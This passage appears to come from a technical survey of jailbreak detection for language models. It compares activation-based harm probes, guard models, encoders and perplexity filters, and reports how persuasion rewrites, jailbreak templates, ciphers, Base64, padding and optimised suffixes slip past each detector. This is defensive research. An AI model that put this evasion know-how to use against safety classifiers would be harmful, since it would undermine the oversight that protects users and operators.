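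Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, as adding the refusal direction does. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models, so a stronger harm signal isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each instruction with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, the right reply is "No", which is also the kind of word a refusal direction should favour. Adding a direction that represents harm should change that reply to "Certainly", while adding one that only pushes the model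 towards refusing should leave it as "No".

On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not change it. For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is causal evidence because the prompt stayed the same and only the activations changed. If both directions had carried the same signal, adding or subtracting either one should have had the same effect on the reply.

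The comparison is flawed because the two interventions covered different tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but added the refusal direction everywhere because it otherwise had almost no effect. The refusal direction might therefore have pushed the model towards the word "No" strongly enough to hide a change in its judgement of harm. The version limited to the instruction makes this less likely, because a refusal direction that changed that judgement should have had some effect there too.

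Later work on other models supports the separation, with qualifications. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the absolute cosine similarity between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. English and several Indian languages largely shared a harm direction. However, even at the best layer, harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.95 standard deviations along this direction. If the scores were normally distributed, that would give an AUROC of about 0.75, too low for a useful detector.

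Refusal can still depend on harm when the cosine is low. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming wording separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 120 prompts for each combination. The model refused every harmful prompt, even those without alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless prompts with such words and 8% of those without them. A harm probe gave the alarming but harmless prompts an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful ones, so relying on such a probe could have avoided many of these false refusals. The study concludes that refusal mainly tracks harm, and that false refusals triggered by keywords had exaggerated the separation measured on XSTest.

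Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached a similar view of OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of directions for moral content, but in Llama 3.1 refusal seemed to depend on the wider set. In most of these models, then, the harm signal seems to be an input to refusal. The harm and refusal signals usually agree, so a harm reader adds information only when they differ.

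### Latent Guard against Llama Guard 3

Latent Guard blocks a prompt when $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ is positive. Zhao and colleagues computed its cluster centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
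|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with GCG suffixes | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless prompts that the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

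Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. The model refused none of the prompts in the first four rows, so everything Latent Guard caught there is a gain over the model's own behaviour. The last row matters less in practice, because the model would still refuse those harmless prompts.

Its largest loss was on template attacks against Qwen2, and differences between types of harm may have contributed. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2's harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with its directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. When they used the reply task on requests from that category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction produced "No" in up to 100% of cases. The rate was only 32% when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning,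 and 52% when they subtracted an average over all categories. A single harmful centre may therefore fit some kinds of harm badly.

The main comparison also leaves out ordinary harmless traffic. Zhao and colleagues tested that separately on ToxicChat, where Latent Guard did much worse:

| Detector | Safe messages passed | Unsafe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 | 35.3% | 72.7% |
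| Latent Guard on Llama 3 | 83.5% | 31.7% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 80.1% | 34.0% |

The Llama 2 version flagged 64.7% of safe messages, so some of its high scores against jailbreaks may come from a threshold that is far too low for real traffic. But it wasn't flagging everything, since it passed every refused harmless prompt in the first test. The threshold was zero for all three models, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best value may be different.

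Latent Guard's performance depends just as much on which examples define its harmful centre. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected 21.5% of sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the same dataset to the harmful centre (they mention 50), it detected 94.1%. The plain harmful requests in the main test came from Sorry-Bench, which also supplied some of the examples for the harmful centre, so that test was easier than wholly unfamiliar traffic would be.

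The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for larger models. When they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests, the harm scores barely changed, which suggests that the signal doesn't depend closely on refusal training.

### Why persuasion is harder

Suffix and template attacks usually leave the harmful request in the prompt, whereas persuasion attacks rewrite it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a request for a plan to hack a government database becomes a hypothetical exercise that is supposed to help defenders. After such a rewrite, the model's activations may not resemble those for a plain harmful request at any token.

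Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes made the harm score negative. A harm reader then fails along with the model, which is the last case in the table of signals above. Reading a different token or layer would help only if a harm signal survived there. Luo and colleagues tested attention-based harm scores on Llama and found that they tended to rank successful attacks below failed ones, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to persuasion.

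Llama Guard 3 missed far more persuasion attacks than Latent Guard did, so ignoring the protected model's activations did not solve the problem here either. But some of these misses may not be real, because Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. A model might have answered the rewritten hacking request with ordinary security advice, in which case letting the prompt through would have been harmless.

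### Harm signals earlier in the prompt

When an attack leaves the request intact, a detector may miss a harm signal because it reads the wrong token position. The last-token probes in *Before the Last Token* caught about 95% of plain harmful requests on each of three models. When the same requests were placed inside jailbreak templates, they caught 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9% on Mistral-7B and 63.6% on OLMo3-7B. Larger probes didn't reliably help, and on OLMo3 the largest caught only 55.7%.

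The study then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Text matching found the original request in 279 of the 696 missed prompts, and the probes flagged the request in all 279. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. The study could not run this check on the other 417 prompts, where the template may have altered the request's wording.

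Blocking every prompt that scores high at any token would stop all the jailbreaks, but also every harmless prompt in XSTest. SALO also keeps the strongest response from any position but avoids this problem, presumably because its filters learned to do so in training.

*Before the Last Token* instead compared whole sequences of activations. It reduced the activation at each token to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states (two in this case), each of which tends to produce certain values. For a prompt of $T$ tokens with reduced activations $z_1, \ldots, z_T$, the score is:

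$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_1,\ldots,z_T) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_1,\ldots,z_T)\right]$$

A high score means that the sequence is more typical of harmful prompts. The threshold came from plain training prompts only.

| Model | Missed jailbreaks recovered | XSTest false positives, last token | XSTest false positives, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
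| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

Both improvements are large. However, the study doesn't test harmless requests inside the same templates, so the score may partly reflect the template rather than the harm. It also doesn't check which of the missed prompts the models would have answered, so some of the recovered prompts may be attacks that would have failed anyway. The study presents the method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector.

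### Combining layers

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, searched across layers instead of tokens, training a small probe on the last token at every layer. They found that probes on different layers missed different attacks. On Qwen3-4B, for example, probes on the early layers detected harmful prompts introduced as fiction, while those on the final layers missed most of them. Their detector, Sentinel, combines activations from five to eight layers, chosen because their probes were individually accurate and responded differently to a range of attacks.

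Liu and colleagues report that wrappers such as role-play reduced refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%, which fits the idea that a harm signal can survive when refusal fails. They also say that Sentinel halves false negatives compared with the model's own refusals, but their detailed results compare it with the model's safety ratings instead. They asked the model to rate each prompt's safety from 0 to 100 and counted scores below 50 as harmful. These ratings can differ from refusals, because a model may rate a prompt as unsafe and still answer it, or rate it as safe and refuse.

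Sentinel missed far fewer prompts than these ratings did. On I2P, a benchmark of inappropriate prompts, the share missed fell from 32.3% to 7.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.3% to 24.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. But three of the four test sets in this comparison, including I2P, contain prompts meant for image generators, so results on them are weak evidence about jailbreaks of a language model.

The remaining set, Labelled, mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. With Llama-3.1-8B, Sentinel flagged about 96% of the harmless items in this set, as calculated from its precision and recall. About 84% of all the items were harmful, so flagging every item would have matched Sentinel's accuracy. The self-ratings also had a higher AUROC than Sentinel on all four Qwen models in this comparison.

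Its training data may explain this. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 generated sentences about happy home life. A probe could separate these by learning to recognise home scenes, and it might then classify almost anything else as harmful. Sentinel's 91% detection rate on a set of jailbreak prompts is hard to interpret for the same reason.

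Using several layers made the detector harder to fool. Liu and colleagues optimised suffixes to get harmful prompts past a single-layer probe, and succeeded every time, after about 13 steps on average. Against the full multi-layer Sentinel, the same method succeeded in at most 58% of cases after up to 500 steps.

### Detecting the jailbreak instead of the harm

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones. They stacked the activations for many prompts into a three-dimensional array (prompt by token by activation) and used a standard decomposition to summarise each prompt in 20 numbers. The classifiers worked well on all eight models they tested, often from the early layers.

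Three of those models were base models with no safety training, so the signal can't depend on a learned refusal. It probably doesn't measure harm either. The jailbreaks were mainly instructions to adopt a persona, play a role or ignore safety rules, and a classifier could detect that style regardless of what the user wanted. Such a classifier might flag a harmless role-play and pass a plain request for a bomb recipe. The test included no GCG or PAIR attacks, which look quite different.

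Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to interfere with the attack. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which others had removed refusal behaviour, and skipped any layer where the predicted probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 failed to produce a harmful answer, though garbled output counted as a successful defence. Of 100 benign prompts, 94 still got a normal answer. They don't report how many of the jailbreak prompts would have produced a harmful answer without the intervention, so its effect may be smaller than 78% suggests.

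### Harm or wording?

The most serious objection to harm readers is that they may detect the way harmful prompts are usually written rather than the harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token at the last layer of models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but caught only 0% to 30.5% of prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from a different source. A basic classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the training datasets' new prompts.

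Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the researchers reworded the same prompts more freely, so the probes had evidently learned a great deal about phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which suggests they relied on alarming words.

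Such a collapse isn't inevitable. The last-token probes in *Before the Last Token* caught at least 96% of plain HarmBench requests on all three models, although they had been trained on other data. Zhao and colleagues' reply task also gives a reason beyond classification accuracy to think that their direction represents harmfulness. Latent Guard judged harmless between 78.5% and 100% of the alarming but harmless prompts that its models had refused, so alarming words alone can't explain its judgements. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on innocent requests phrased like harmful ones, the kind on which Wang and colleagues' probes failed.

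## How do external classifiers judge a prompt, and what do they share with the protected model?

An external classifier judges a prompt based on its own training and, in some designs, a policy that the operator writes. Its verdict therefore doesn't depend on signals from the protected model, though the classifier and the model sometimes share an origin.

### Guard models and written policies

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set the pattern for most later guard models by turning moderation into an instruction. The guard receives a numbered list of harm categories, each with a description of what it allows and forbids, followed by the conversation and a request to assess the user's message. It replies "safe" or "unsafe", and in the second case adds the categories that the message violates. Each of the two words is a single token, so the operator can take a score from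 the first token of the reply without waiting for the rest:

$$s(x) = p_\phi(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{policy}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\phi$ stands for the guard's weights. The operator blocks the prompt if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

Inan and colleagues at Meta built the guard by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research, and Meta's in-house red team labelled them. The resulting dataset had 13,997 prompts, of which 7,228 were safe. The harmful prompts were spread very unevenly across topics, with 3,915 on criminal planning but only 89 on suicide and self-harm.

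During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted from the policy every category that a prompt violated and changed the correct reply to "safe". For example, a request for an illegal gun is unsafe under a policy with a weapons category, but safe if the policy covers only sexual content. The guard therefore had to learn to apply the policy it was given instead of one fixed idea of harm. Inan and colleagues report that it could also follow new policies without further training, sometimes with two to four examples per category. However, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, expect new uses of Llama Guard to require retraining.

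Later guards mostly keep this design and change the base model. Llama Guard 2 and 3 are built on Llama 3 models, Qwen3Guard on Alibaba's Qwen3, and Granite Guardian on IBM's Granite. GuardReasoner differs more because it writes an analysis of the prompt before giving a verdict.

### Encoders and synthetic training data

Guard models are large for a task that needs only a yes-or-no answer, and encoder classifiers are much smaller. An encoder such as BERT or DeBERTa reads the whole text at once and produces a label instead of writing a reply. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, has 86 million parameters, about one eightieth as many as the first Llama Guard. This kind of encoder isn't given a written policy, so what it classifies as an attack depends entirely on the labelled examples in its training data.

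To build its Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, Anthropic started with a list of rules, called a constitution, about which content to allow and which to forbid. A language model then wrote examples of both, and the developers trained the classifiers on this synthetic data. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain. In their *SoK* survey, Wang and colleagues list the method among those that check both prompts and answers and need no access to the protected model's internals. The classifiers could still inherit gaps from the model that writes the examples. If that model rarely produces a certain kind of disguised request, the training data will contain few of them.

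### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter doesn't look for harm at all, only for improbable text. For a text of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given those before it. If every token has probability 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) capped false positives on safe prompts at about 1%, which gave a perplexity threshold of 106.

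Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with probability 1/20, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix of gibberish in which each token has probability 1/10,000. The perplexity rises to about 447, so the filter blocks the prompt. If the attacker puts 160 more tokens of ordinary text before the suffix, the perplexity falls to about 37 and the prompt passes.

Fluent attacks don't need the padding. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter stopped 96% of GCG attacks made for Vicuna-13B and 38% of those made for Llama-3-8B, but none of the attacks from the other eight methods. The filter is almost entirely independent of the protected model, but it is useful against only one family of attacks.

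### What an operator gains from a separate judge

The main practical advantage of an external classifier is that an operator can use it with a model whose weights are secret. Yang and colleagues developed their guard with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer assistant on a language model. Such a company can put a classifier in front of the model even if it can't inspect or retrain the model. It can also keep the same classifier when it switches models, whereas a probe on activations must be retrained for each new model.

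A separate policy can also be stricter than the protected model's training. For example, a toll-road company might not want its assistant to discuss weapons at all, but a general-purpose model would answer a question about the history of the musket. A detector that measures the model's resistance to a prompt would have little basis for flagging that question.

The cost in computation varies enormously. Zizzo and colleagues timed detectors on the same graphics card:

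| Detector | Memory | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa encoder | 0.37 GB | 0.02 seconds |
| Llama Guard 2 | 16.1 GB | 0.14 seconds |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 16.3 GB | 0.95 seconds |
| SmoothLLM | 13.5 GB | 18 seconds |

SmoothLLM is in the table only for comparison. The user may not notice the delay from a fast guard, because the operator can run the guard alongside the protected model and stop the answer if the guard flags the prompt.

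### Prompts that the judge cannot read

A more serious problem arises when the protected model can interpret a disguised prompt and the guard can't. Yang and colleagues applied ten kinds of jailbreak to each of 1,879 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 81.6% of the plain requests but 57.5% of the jailbreaks. Encoding lowered detection the most. The guard flagged 32.7% of requests translated into Zulu, 4.8% of those in a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet), and 2.6% of those in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

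These misses matter only if the protected model can read the prompt and answers it harmfully, which Yang and colleagues did not test. A small model might reply to a Caesar cipher with nonsense. But operators have a reason to choose a guard smaller than the model it protects, because the guard has to run on every prompt. The larger model is then more likely to be able to decode the text. An internal detector avoids part of this problem because it gets its information from the same model that has to understand the request. It might not avoid all of it, since the model could decode the text while writing its answer, after the detector has judged the prompt.

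To address this, Yang and colleagues decoded the prompt first. Their program tries Base64, then checks whether the language is Zulu and translates it if so, then tries the possible Caesar shifts until the text looks like English. This raised Llama Guard 3's overall detection rate from 57.7% to 76.2% and added about 38 milliseconds per prompt. Additional training on 940 jailbreaks brought the rate to 94.1%. However, the training examples came from the same ten kinds of attack as the test, and the decoder handles only the test's three encodings, so an attacker who invents another cipher would avoid it.

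### How detection varies across datasets

Zizzo and colleagues ran 15 defences on two collections of prompts. They trained several small classifiers themselves, so the first collection holds unseen prompts from the datasets they trained on, with 1,844 attacks and 9,543 harmless prompts. The second comes from nine other datasets and has 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts. They give recall $R$ (the share of attacks caught) and precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks). The false-positive rate follows from these and the numbers of attacks $N_a$ and harmless prompts $N_h$:

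$$\text{FPR} = \frac{N_a}{N_h}\,R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

For DeBERTa on the second collection, the false-positive rate is (376 / 10,327) × 0.91 × (1 / 0.533 − 1), or about 2.9%. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, with the calculated false-positive rate in brackets. The perplexity filter's rate on the second collection comes from its published accuracy, because its precision is too close to zero for the formula.

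| Detector | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa encoder | 96.3 (0.4) | 91.0 (2.9) |
| BERT encoder | 91.7 (0.5) | 74.7 (3.1) |
| Random forest on single words | 61.8 (0.1) | 39.6 (under 0.1) |
| ProtectAI v2, a ready-made DeBERTa encoder | 21.7 (0.6) | 55.1 (1.5) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3 (0.8) | 49.7 (2.2) |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6 (1.9) | 94.4 (5.2) |
| Vicuna-13B told to apply a written policy | 84.7 (36) | 51.9 (63) |
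| Vicuna-13B's own refusals | 63.7 (4.8) | 45.7 (8.8) |
| Perplexity filter | 9.1 (10) | 0.3 (15) |

The two DeBERTa classifiers have the same architecture but very different results, so the choice of training data mattered far more than the type of network. Llama Guard 2 caught only slightly more attacks than Vicuna refused on its own, though with many fewer false alarms. Granite Guardian did much better than Llama Guard 2 at catching attacks. (Zizzo and colleagues work at IBM, which makes Granite Guardian.)

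A capable model with a written policy isn't necessarily a good guard. Vicuna, which was given a policy but no special training for the task, rejected more than half of the harmless prompts in the second collection, partly because the policy banned code and garbled language as well as harmful requests.

Zizzo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the encoders' success. Public datasets may cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough for a classifier that needs little compute to learn to spot them. Alternatively, guard models may generalise better to new attacks, but the public datasets may be too narrow to show it.

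Wang and colleagues' results favour the second interpretation. They tested 13 defence set-ups against nine attack methods. This table gives the percentage of attacks that each input-side detector missed when protecting Llama-3-8B. The last row gives the percentage that drew a harmful answer from the model with no detector, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Detector | Jailbreaks from the web | GCG | TAP | DrAttack | Bengali | ActorAttack |
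|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 8 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Llama Guard | 56.3 | 39 | 46 | 84 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| WildGuard | 3.3 | 2 | 6 | 50 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.9 | 0 | 7 | 36 | 34.9 | 74.0 |
| No detector (harmful answers) | 7.8 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 4.4 | 22.7 |

TAP uses a second language model to search for fluent rewordings, DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and ActorAttack spreads it over several messages. Prompt Guard, the small encoder, caught every jailbreak from the web but almost nothing from TAP or DrAttack. It seems to have learned what popular jailbreaks look like. GuardReasoner caught most attacks of both kinds, but it used the most memory and had the longest delay among the input-side detectors.

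A guard's miss rate alone doesn't show how often the model gives harmful answers. Llama Guard missed 95.2% of the prompts in the Bengali column, but Llama-3 gave a harmful answer to only 4.4% of them, with or without the guard. The model may have refused the rest or answered them too poorly to be useful.

No input-side detector was effective against X-Teaming, in which several cooperating AI agents plan a conversation and revise it as the target responds. Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 91% of these attacks without a detector, and to between 91% and 97% with an external input-side detector.

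The guards with the best detection rates also tended to block more harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues measured this on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic. WildGuard blocked over 10% of them when it classified only the prompt, but under 5% when it also received the model's answer. The highest rate was 22.1%, from a version of SelfDefend, which uses a second copy of a language model to find harmful parts of the prompt.

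Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with Vicuna-13B, which has weaker safety training. The 1,000 jailbreaks from the web were the same for both models. GradSafe, which uses the protected model's gradients, missed 59.9% of them with Llama-3 and 99.4% with Vicuna. Llama Guard missed 56.3% with both. GuardReasoner, which doesn't depend on the protected model's safety training, helped more with Vicuna. Across all nine attack methods, it reduced the average share of attacks that succeeded from 64.9% to 15.6% on Vicuna, and from 23.7% to 13.5% on Llama-3.

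### SIREN, a guard made from another model's activations

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector that falls between a probe and a guard model. It runs the text through a general-purpose language model and classifies that model's activations instead of asking it for a verdict. SIREN is an internal detector if it uses the protected model and an external classifier if it uses a different one. As an external classifier, it relies on what the second model learned about harm before any training as a guard.

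SIREN averages the activations over all tokens at each layer, and trains a probe on each layer with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It keeps the neurons with the largest weights. In one version of Llama-3.2-1B, this left 571 of 32,706. It then gives layer $\ell$ a weight based on how well that layer's probe did on validation data:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

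Here $f_\ell$ is the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. The weights range from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best. A small neural network makes the final decision from the weighted neurons of all layers.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same base models, on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts and answers. The table gives average F1 scores.

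| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |

The comparison favours SIREN because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, so it had learned how each benchmark's makers separate safe from harmful. On WildGuard's benchmark, the one most closely related to jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard beat SIREN at both sizes. SIREN still outperformed the guards on a collection of reasoning traces that it hadn't been trained on, so familiarity with the benchmarks probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.

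Jiao and colleagues estimate that SIREN needs about a quarter of the computation of a guard model of the same size, because it doesn't generate a reply. It adds even less computation when it uses the protected model's own activations, but the detector then has to change with the model. *ADTGuard* (2026), which uses SIREN as a baseline, fits a separate version for each base model.

### Shared origins

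The first Llama Guard and the Llama 2 chat models have the same base model and developer, so they may share some weaknesses. However, Inan and colleagues say that they kept the guard's labelling separate from the red-teaming of Meta's production models.

A guard and the model it protects can share a definition of harm even when the two models are unrelated. Two of the attack datasets in Zizzo and colleagues' benchmark depend on what safety-trained models refuse. Do-Not-Answer contains questions generated with GPT-4 and selected because a responsible model would decline them. MaliciousInstruct contains harmful instructions that ChatGPT wrote while jailbroken, all of which it refused under normal conditions. A guard can score well on such prompts without catching anything that a safety-trained model would have answered. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so it could account for about a quarter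 of the 376 attacks in the second collection.

The best evidence that related language models make similar mistakes comes from tasks other than jailbreak detection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. In a regression, sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with 6.6 points more. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

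If guards behave similarly, choosing one from another family would remove only a modest part of the overlap. But the comparison is loose, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both had failed. A guard that misses a harmful prompt can give only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure for jailbreaks is how often the guard and the protected model fail together. None of these studies compares that rate between same-family and different-family pairs of guards and protected models.

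Jiao and colleagues combined versions of SIREN based on different models, which provides a small indirect test. They concluded that mixing the Qwen and Llama families tended to work better than staying within one, but their results for pairs don't support this. The two same-family pairs had an average F1 of 86.4, and the four mixed pairs averaged 86.1. With so few combinations, a difference that small could be chance.

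Wang and colleagues' figures allow a more direct check, because Vicuna-13B and the first Llama Guard both descend from Llama 2. Of the 1,000 jailbreaks from the web, Vicuna answered 474 harmfully and Llama Guard missed 563. If these failures were unrelated, about 267 prompts would have got past both, but only 194 did. Llama-3, which is a generation further from the guard, answered 78 prompts harmfully, and the guard missed 62 of them, more than the 44 expected if the failures were unrelated.

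A likely reason for that pattern is that Llama-3 refused most of the blatant requests, which are also the easiest for a guard to detect, so the prompts that still worked were hard for both. Common ancestry can't explain the pattern. This evidence comes from one guard and one collection of prompts, but it suggests that a protected model with better safety training can share more failures with its guard, whichever model families they come from.

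## Do internal scores flag the jailbreaks that succeed?

Most published tests of jailbreak detectors either count every attempt, whether or not it succeeded, or include only prompts that have already got past the model, so they don't show whether a detector scores successful attacks differently from failed ones. Luo and colleagues compared the two directly and found the reversed ranking mentioned earlier, in which Llama's internal scores were lower for successful attacks than for failed ones.

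### The matched experiment

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and sent each to Llama-3.1-8B twice, once plain and once inside one of five fixed jailbreak templates. One template told the model to play an unrestricted expert, and another claimed that an authorised security test had suspended the model's usual refusals. Harmful and harmless requests got the same five templates, so a detector couldn't separate them by recognising the template. Llama Guard 3 then judged whether each answer to a harmful request was harmful.

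Their main internal score comes from a method called Active Attention Probing. It inserts three artificial tokens into the system prompt, which comes before the user's text, and measures how much attention the last token of the whole prompt pays to them:

$$z_{\ell,h}(x) = \sum_{j \in P} A^{\ell,h}_{qj}$$

Here $P$ is the set of positions of the three tokens, $q$ is the last position, and $A^{\ell,h}_{qj}$ is the attention weight from $q$ to $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. A classifier built from decision trees turns the values from 20 heads into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, and gave it no information about which attacks succeed.

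The inserted tokens give the detector a fixed position to read. Earlier attention-based detectors read positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper changes both the text and the position where the detector reads it. The researchers used the inserted tokens only for scoring, and Llama answered the original prompts.

The score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out BeaverTails data. Adding wrappers to the JailbreakBench requests made the harmful ones harder to distinguish from harmless ones, lowering the score's AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. The wrappers also raised the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from 5% to 27%.

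Wrapping shrank the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests from about 0.65 to 0.39. Almost all of that change came from the harmful requests. The effects that Luo and colleagues report imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of harmless ones by about 0.03.

### Successful attacks rank below failed ones

Outcome AUROC is AUROC calculated on harmful prompts only. It measures how well a score ranks successful attacks above failed ones. Pairing each of the 27 successes with each of the 73 failures gives 1,971 pairs, and a tie counts as half. The internal score had an outcome AUROC of 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), so the successful attack had the higher score in only about a fifth of the pairs.

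An outcome AUROC of 0.220 is roughly what a faithful detector should produce. If a model refuses a prompt whenever its internal harm signal exceeds some level, and a detector uses the same signal as its score, every successful attack scores below every failed one and the outcome AUROC is 0. A detector whose scores have no relation to the model's refusals would get about 0.5, and one that scored highest on the prompts the model misses would get more than 0.5. On this reading, 0.220 suggests that the detector's score and Llama's refusals are substantially related.

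The reversal also appeared without the wrappers. Five of the plain harmful requests got harmful answers, and these also tended to have low scores, with an outcome AUROC of 0.128. Of the 95 requests that failed without a wrapper, 23 succeeded with one, and the outcome AUROC across all 95 was 0.254.

Differences between wrappers explain some of the reversal's size, though. Two of the five wrappers produced 21 of the 27 successes, and the other three produced two each. About 85% of the pairs compare prompts in different wrappers, so a wrapper that both lowers scores and works well will make the reversal look stronger. When Luo and colleagues compared only prompts in the same wrapper, the outcome AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.323, with an interval of 0.178 to 0.472, which is still below chance.

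The study also computed four other internal scores on the same prompts. One used rare ordinary words in place of the learned tokens, and one inserted nothing. The other two were adapted from the published detectors AttentionDefense, which measures attention to the system prompt, and HiddenDetect, which checks each layer for refusal words. The adaptations differ from the originals in several ways, so their results may not hold for the published versions.

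| Score | Intent AUROC, plain | Intent AUROC, wrapped | Outcome AUROC, wrapped (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 (0.109–0.343) |
| Rare words | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 (0.101–0.300) |
| Nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 (0.062–0.252) |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 (0.061–0.244) |
| Refusal words | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 (0.126–0.383) |
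| Llama Guard 3 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 (0.500–0.521) |

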